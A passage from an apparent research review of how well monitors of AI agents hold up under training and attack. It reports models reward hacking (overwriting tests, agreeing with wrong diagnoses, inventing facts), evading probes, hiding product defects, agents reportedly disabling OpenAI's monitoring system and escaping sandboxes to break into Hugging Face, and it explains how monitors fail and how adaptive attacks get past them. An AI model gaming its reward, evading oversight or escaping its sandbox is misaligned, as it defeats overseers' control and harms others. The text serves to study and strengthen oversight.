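- the monitor's detection rate before and after training, at the same false-alarm rate
- the rate of misconduct according to the independent check
- the results of every run, since runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes choices such as the order of the training data, can end very differently
- performance on the task, because an agent that stops trying may also stop misbehaving
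- for a probe, how much its score on the same text drifts during training.

The number of runs limits what a good result can prove. If none of three runs ends in misconduct, the true share that would could still be as high as 63%, with 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for harmless episodes. If none of ten does, the limit is 26%.

Drift is the difference between two readings of one text x:

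drift = s(A′(x)) − s(A(x)),

where A′(x) stands for the trained model's activations on that text and A(x) for the original model's. Suppose a probe's average score on harmful responses falls from 0.8 to 0.3 during training. If the probe gives the new responses an average of 0.6 when the original model reads them, changes in the text account for 0.2 of the fall and changes in the activations for the other 0.3. The drift is −0.3. A monitor that reads only text cannot drift in this way.

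### Three environments and ten seeds

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with a flaw in the reward. In each one, the model learned to exploit the flaw (reward hacking) without being prompted to.

| Environment | Misconduct | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Overwriting the function that tests the code | Running the original tests |
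| Medical advice | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Comparing the advice with a physician's answer |
| Biographies | Adding many false details | Checking the claims against Wikipedia |

Every experiment used ten seeds. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The model did not write out its reasoning, so the monitors worked on its responses alone. One monitor was a probe trained on other examples of deception, and the other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, acting as a judge.

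In the programming environment, most runs still ended in reward hacking when an alarm only reduced the reward. A run counted as a failure if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half the original model's.

Judges' accuracy before training predicted success poorly. For example, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate on labelled responses from before training (85.7% and 85.2%), but models trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

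A second monitor did not provide an independent check. In three runs trained with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three monitors not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues built simulated monitors to separate the effect of accuracy from that of the pattern of errors. These monitors started with the correct label for each response and flipped some labels at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, they matched or beat the probe and the judge at both preventing misconduct and preserving performance, even where the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

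Random errors are harder to exploit because they give the agent nothing to learn. Suppose misconduct comes in several forms, the agent uses form k with probability wₖ, and the monitor detects that form with probability dₖ. The overall detection rate is

D = Σ wₖdₖ.

Training can change every wₖ. If the monitor misses 10% of each form at random, every dₖ is 0.9 and D stays at 0.9 whatever the agent does. If the monitor always detects some forms and always misses others, D may also start at 0.9, but it falls as training shifts the agent towards the missed forms, as in the earlier example of routes A and B.

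Even a monitor with random errors has to be accurate enough to make misconduct unprofitable. In the programming environment, passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and an alarm cost 3. Let a be the accuracy of a simulated monitor and q the chance that an honest attempt passes:

1. A successful exploit earns 3.5 − 3a on average.
2. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3q − 3(1 − a), because the monitor wrongly penalises a share 1 − a of honest attempts.
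3. Honesty therefore pays better when a > 1 − q/2.

When exploits began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly, so the break-even accuracy was 82.5%. With a 90% accurate monitor, an exploit was worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt 1.25. With a 70% accurate monitor, an exploit was worth 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65. The 70% accurate monitor did at least as well as the real ones, which is therefore better evidence that the real monitors were weak than that the 70% accurate one was strong.

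These simulated monitors are useful only for comparison, because building one requires the correct labels. An operator can still test whether a real monitor's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of response.

### Probes trained in the same environment

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on responses from the programming environment itself, using three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned to exploit the flaw. Before it was used in training, this probe had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the probe trained on other examples of deception.

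They then repeated those three runs with the new probe. None ended in reward hacking, and the probe's average drift was 0.00. The new probe also suppressed the misconduct on seven new seeds, but its scores drifted by −0.32 in those runs, about as much as the −0.24 for the original probe, which had failed to prevent misconduct.

An operator who looked only at the agent's behavior would have thought the probe worked equally well on old and new seeds. The drift suggests that the probe's readings on the new seeds no longer meant the same thing as before training, so the operator should recalibrate it before using it as a runtime monitor.

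False alarms can cause drift too. In one run with a low alarm threshold, the original probe flagged about 60% of responses early in training, although the model never started reward hacking. By the end, the alarms had almost stopped and the probe's scores had drifted by −0.2. The drop in false alarms does not show whether the probe could still detect misconduct.

### Design changes that helped

Larger and more frequent penalties prevented more misconduct, but they also caused more drift in probes. Wong and colleagues measured the monitor's influence as the average size of its penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 training steps. The correlation between this ratio and the share of failed runs was −0.65. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were almost all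 wrong.

Screening, which removes flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, eliminated drift in probes but did not always prevent misconduct. Even when the researchers screened with the correct labels, so that no reward hack remained in the training data, four of ten runs ended in reward hacking. The labels covered only responses that overwrote the tests and also failed the original ones, so training could still reinforce overwriting in responses that contained correct code. Even perfect detection of a narrowly defined harm may leave closely related conduct in place.

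Easier problems also reduced reward hacking. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. The break-even formula suggests that easier problems should help with a monitor too. The original model solved 20% of the hardest set and 49% of the easiest, which would lower the required accuracy from 90% to about 76%.

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They used lower alarm thresholds, easier problems, screening for the probes, and a more capable judge. The table gives the change in the misconduct rate compared with training without a monitor.

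| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced misconduct to the level of models trained without the flaw and lowered performance by at most 1.2 points. In the biography environment, the improved judge raised the share of correct claims from 11% to 32%, compared with 49% for models trained without the flaw. The probe detected 68% of examples before training but only about 30% of the false biographies produced during training.

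These gains came with many false alarms. At its improved setting, the medical probe had a false-alarm rate of 48% per response on labelled examples. That rate is acceptable for screening, because a false alarm only removes one harmless response from the training data. The same setting would be useless for a runtime monitor that stops the agent or calls a person.

### Near-zero scores with very different conduct

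Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested whether an operator without an independent check can safely treat a falling monitor score as evidence of success. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems, with a reward based on one visible test per problem. Two hidden tests per problem served as the independent check. Code that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as an exploit.

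Before training, they tested four monitors on 256 recorded responses, half of them exploits. A language model acting as a judge had an AUROC of 0.505, no better than chance, so they dropped it. A probe scored 0.775, and two monitors of the model's written reasoning, called SCL and Cut, scored 0.751 and 0.732.

SCL and Cut estimate how early the model settles on its answer:

1. The monitor cuts off the written reasoning at a chosen point.
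2. The current version of the model writes four answers from there.
3. The monitor calculates the share of these answers that match the one the model eventually gave.

A high share suggests that the answer did not depend on the rest of the reasoning, as with code written only to pass the visible test. Cut measures the share at one point, a quarter of the way through the reasoning, while SCL takes a weighted average over five points.

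Zhou and Tao trained the model three times under each monitor, changing only the seed. The table shows the results for 128 responses at the end of each run. The score without a monitor is on SCL's scale.

| Monitor in training | Run | Median score | Exploits | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| SCL | 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
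| Cut | 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Cut | 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in all six monitored runs, although the exploit rate ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The average score was no better a guide to the exploit rate. Under Cut, the run with the most exploits had the lowest average, 0.020, while the other two runs averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

The penalty was part of the problem because it applied only to responses that scored above the average for their prompt. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that, without an absolute standard, a near-zero score was easy to reach. A different penalty might make the score more informative, but an operator would still need the hidden tests to check whether it did.

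In the three runs with fewer exploits, between 70% and 79% of the code that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the other monitored runs. Training lasted only 120 steps, and one of the SCL runs did not turn mainly to exploits until step 96, so these three runs might also have done so with more training.

Three runs per monitor are also too few to rank SCL and Cut. Suppose all three runs under one monitor had failed and all three under the other had succeeded. Two of the 20 ways to distribute three failures among six runs are this one-sided, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time.

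### The probe that was read in the wrong place

The probe's results need separate treatment because its score was already near one in a billion at the first recorded step, before training could have taught the model anything about the probe. The score stayed there while all three runs under the probe ended with exploit rates of 95% to 97%.

Zhou and Tao had validated the probe on activations at the end of the model's code. During training, however, the software read the probe after adding a short exchange that asked whether the model had answered truthfully. The score hardly varied there, so the penalty gave the model almost no reason to change. These runs were effectively training without a monitor, and they do not show whether a working probe would have prevented the exploits.

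To catch an error like this before training starts, researchers can run the complete training software on known harmful and harmless responses and check that the monitor still separates them.

### Settings that produced honest models

Zhou and Tao took their training set-up from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, who trained language models under deception probes while varying the detector's penalty α and the limit on policy change β. According to Zhou and Tao, honest policies emerged when α and β were both high enough. When β was low, reward hacking and evasion of the probe were common.

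Zhou and Tao used a β of 0.0001, which lies in that unfavourable range, so their high exploit rates may not apply to training with a tighter limit. The earlier work had linked drift to training that adjusts the activations directly to lower the probe's score, but Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause it.

The probe can also read a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training. The agent can then change the text that the copy reads but not how the copy represents it, so drift cannot affect the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma-3-12B. Its probes rewarded the model for correcting or retracting a doubtful claim.

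After 360 training steps, the model made 10% fewer false claims in ordinary answers. The reduction reached 58% when probes also flagged doubtful claims during operation and the system chose the best of 32 attempts to correct each one. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the reduction did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

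The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, although Prasad and colleagues tested this on only one seed. The check on false claims was only partly independent, because the language model that graded the final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also supplied the probes' training labels.

### Training for readable reasoning

Written reasoning can become less informative even when no monitor influences the reward. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on programming, mathematics and the translation of theorems into a formal language, each with a flawed reward. When the model trained on the task reward alone, the accuracy of a monitor reading its reasoning fell sharply in mathematics and theorem translation.

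Adding the monitor to the reward further reduced the monitor's accuracy in all three environments. In the programming environment, reward hacking declined for about 400 steps and then returned, so a test that ended at step 400 would have appeared successful.

The paper also derives a limit on how much written reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property to be detected, such as whether the answer is an exploit. The best possible monitor that reads the reasoning can exceed the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt by at most

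√(2I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information in nats that the reasoning adds about Y. If it adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If it adds nothing, no monitor can benefit from reading it.

The researchers therefore rewarded reasoning that helps to predict the output. For an output o that follows reasoning z, the reward is based on

ln p(o | x, z) − ln[(1/n) Σ p(o | x, zₖ)],

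where the sum covers all n pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for the same prompt x. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group, the result is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the choice of reasoning makes no difference, the result is zero. The calculation needs no labels for misconduct.

With this term added, the monitor remained accurate during training in the programming and mathematics environments. The programming model stopped reward hacking, and the mathematics model never started. In the theorem environment, the term helped less, and some reward hacking remained.

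In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the group used the same idea as a separate stage of training, with no task reward or feedback from a monitor. They started from a programming model that had already learned to evade a monitor of its reasoning. They limited how much the model's output could vary for a given piece of reasoning, and concentrated the training on the least informative reasoning.

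| Model | Exploits | Correct code | Detection rate on exploits | False-alarm rate per harmless response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After it | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After it, without the limit on output changes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After a reward for longer reasoning instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The false-alarm rates before and after the new training are similar, so the higher detection rate is a real improvement. Per 1,000 responses, the number of undetected exploits would fall from about 851 to 167. Most of this drop comes from the model exploiting the flaw less often, since the monitor still misses nearly two-thirds of the remaining exploits. Longer reasoning alone had little effect on detection.

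The method also worked on a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects. The model denied a defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations before the new training and in 24.5% afterwards. The monitor detected 39.5% of these denials before the training and 93.1% afterwards.

Both probes and text monitors benefited. On HarmBench, the set of harmful requests used in the earlier forecasting study, a linear probe predicted unsafe responses with a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, up from 71.4%. A language model reading the same partial reasoning improved from 63.8% to 74.6%. On two similar benchmarks, both kinds of monitor gained 3 to 5 points, and the probe remained more accurate.

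This is evidence that training can restore some of a monitor's lost detection rate. Anwar and colleagues do not establish how much of the gain would remain after further training or against an agent that tries to evade the monitor.

### Robots and explicit planners

The closest equivalent for robots uses a learned model to give rewards rather than raise alarms. *CriticHack (2026)* trained a robot on a drawer task with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores visual recordings of the robot. In all five training runs in one comparison, the robot succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. Five runs rewarded for true task completion in the simulator improved success at least as much, without increasing wrong-object failures. Three runs with a different learned reward model, RoboReward-8B, showed the same harmful pattern as the Robometer runs.

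This supports the case for an independent check outside language models, because the success rate alone would not have revealed the growing problem. But Robometer evaluates only the robot's visible behavior, so the experiment does not test a monitor of activations or plans.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* uses a robot policy's internal features to score several possible action sequences and chooses the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. The chosen actions scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified policy succeeded in all four. With so few episodes, the result shows only that a higher internal score need not mean better performance.

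*FIERCE (2026)* trains robot policies with feedback on progress and failure, but leaves open whether a failure score stays calibrated after the policy changes. That question matters for any probe whose threshold was set using an earlier version of the agent.

None of these experiments trains an explicit planner under a monitor that reads its plans. The language-model results may not transfer to a planner such as MuZero, because the same search produces its plan and its action, so a penalty on the plan could also change the action. But MuZero's simulated states need not match reality, so evaluators would still have to check a harmless-looking plan after training against what the agent actually did.

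## Red-team exercises and records from deployed monitors

In a red-team exercise, testers try to cause harm without setting off the monitor's alarm. Several AI companies have run such exercises on monitors they use in practice, and have published how often the monitors raise alarms and how quickly they respond. These records cover false alarms and resistance to attack, with some information on timing. None involves an explicit planner or measures lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate.

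### Specifying a stress test

A claim that testers found no way past a monitor means little without the conditions of the test. A report should state:

- who played the adversary, such as employees, outside experts, members of the public or a language model
- what the adversary knew about the monitor, and whether it could see the monitor's scores
- how many hours and attempts it had
- the false-alarm rate, which should be the same for every monitor in a comparison
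- what counted as a miss, including how late an alarm could come and still count as a detection
- whether anyone attacked the monitor again after a repair.

The adversary's knowledge matters because a defence that stops every known attack may fail against an attack designed for it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that attackers who know a defence can bypass most existing safeguards for language models. Research on adversarial machine learning therefore favours adaptive evaluation, in which testers know how the defence works and design attacks to defeat it. Urbina and colleagues' water-plant attacker, who knew the alarm threshold, is an example of an adaptive attacker.

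A monitor's measured miss rate can also depend on the strength of the test adversary. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate rose from 0.5% to 6.4% as they strengthened the adversary.

Repeating the old attacks after a repair shows only that the developer has dealt with those attacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in March and October 2026 that testers had found new vulnerabilities during three-week exercises on internal agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its system, but according to a news article, Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), the testers did not verify the repairs.

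### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect when a user asks the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model while it processes the prompt, so they can raise an alarm before Gemini writes anything.

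A probe gives every token a score and then has to combine these into one score for the prompt. The simplest method is to average them, which works poorly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 1,000 tokens of a million-token prompt. Its tokens score 4 each, the remaining tokens score −1, and the alarm threshold is 0. The average is

(1,000 × 4 − 999,000 × 1) / 1,000,000 ≈ −1.0,

so the monitor misses the request. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but the irrelevant ones can still outweigh them. Even if each token of the request counted 100 times as much as any other, the weighted average in this example would be about −0.5.

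Using the highest token score solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long texts. Any one of a million harmless tokens could produce a stray high score, much as false alarms accumulate over the steps of an episode. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that takes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

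The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text. Except where noted, the researchers trained the probes only on short prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False-alarm rate per long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
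| Preferred probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new way of combining scores achieved most of the improvement without that expense.

Most of the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test of 231 prompts, in which case the preferred probe missed 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14. That difference could be due to chance, but the improvement over the two older probes is too large to be explained that way.

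The monitors also had different false-alarm rates. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks. On ordinary short prompts, the preferred probe raised false alarms 0.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.3%. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, which are easier to mistake for attacks, the probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.1%.

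The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. The researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe decided clear cases alone and sent uncertain ones to the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Flash. Error was lowest when the probe sent on about 8% of prompts, although the margins of error were wide. One version of the cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

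Kramár and colleagues conclude that their improvements to the probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When a language model rewrote short attacks to disguise them, the preferred probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### Anthropic's probes and classifiers

Anthropic also uses a probe as the first stage of a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues designed theirs to stop users from obtaining help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's response as the model writes it, as well as the prompt:

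1. A linear probe scores every exchange between a user and the model.
2. If the score crosses a threshold, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, a second language model checks the text.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second model, and refuses the request if the result is too high.

The probe has to judge an unfinished response, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% risk for the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then weight each position in the training loss by

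wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum covers all positions s in the exchange. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the beginning a low score and raise it once the harm appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which teaches the probe to avoid it. The method therefore favours detecting harm as it begins over forecasting it.

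In tests on recorded attacks, combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, apparently because the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes. This suggests that activations can add useful information to text, although the researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data. Combining the probe and text classifier with equal weights worked nearly as well.

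In the red-team exercise, participants in a bounty programme looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table compares the final system with three earlier designs.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
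|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one discovery is too few to show that it is the most secure. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, participants would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 independent attempts. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The evidence for the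 large reduction in cost is much stronger.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The definition of a miss also affects the result. An attack that obtained five detailed answers would not count as a high-risk vulnerability. In the separate tests on recorded attacks, an alarm at any point in the response counted as a successful defence, even if it came after most of the harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A stricter test would count only alarms that came before the response became useful to the attacker.

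The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic without blocking it. The rate includes correct and false alarms. If nearly all production queries are harmless, the false-alarm rate per query cannot be much above 0.05%, or 500 per million. The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's original classifiers. However, the first system in the paper's comparison would have refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

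### Hostile users and adapting agents

Google's and Anthropic's tests involve hostile users, not an agent adapting to its monitor. A user can change the prompt and try again, but cannot change how the model represents that prompt. Neither company trained its model against the monitor in these tests, so the results do not show how much of a probe's detection rate would remain after such training.

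Companies have begun to use probes on their own agents as well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal traffic whose first layer is a set of activation probes. In later layers, a language model reviews cases and AI agents investigate them before people respond. Monitored agents can also interfere with such a system, and Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026) reported that this had already happened at OpenAI.

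### Review after completion and checks before an action

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and tool use within 30 minutes of the end of a session, then sends suspicious cases to a person.

The detection delay can be much longer than 30 minutes. If an agent does something harmful at minute t of a session lasting T minutes, the delay can be as long as

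(T − t) + 30 minutes.

For a harmful command ten minutes into a three-hour session, that delay is 200 minutes. The alarm comes far too late if the command deletes a database, but if it exposes a password that nobody misuses until the next day, the company may still have time to change the password.

Reviewing only finished sessions becomes less useful as sessions get longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses agents that work for hours, days or weeks. After unwanted behaviour by one such agent, OpenAI introduced a monitor that reads the record of a session while the session is still running. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything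 they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI already knew about these incidents, and it gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

A monitor can also check an action before the agent carries it out, so even a last-moment alarm can prevent the harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. When Codex requests an action beyond those limits, a separate agent approves or denies it.

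In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Assuming nearly all the reviewed actions were harmless, the false-alarm rate was at most about 1% per reviewed action, even if every denial was a mistake. A mistaken denial also does fairly little harm when the agent can find another way to do the task. But the sample does not show how many of the 713 approved actions should have been denied.

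A monitor that checks each action in advance cannot see what the agent will do next. In its account of long-running agents, OpenAI points out that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A review after completion has the full record, and its false alarms take up a reviewer's time without interrupting the agent. Apollo Research, which ran a pilot red-team exercise on Anthropic's system for allowing or blocking an agent's next action, also asked when such a monitor should step in. Anthropic implemented the recommendations from that exercise.

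When an alarm goes to a person, the response time includes reading the alarm, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, reports that its system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed so that its own failure stops the output, which should make it harder for an agent to escape control by disabling it.

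OpenAI has also estimated a lead time for one real incident. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, but would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A day is ample time to stop an agent if someone acts on the alarm. But this is the company's own estimate for a single incident, made in hindsight, and it does not show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

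The incident also raises doubts about the records such a monitor reads. Henry reports that METR found successful alterations in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.
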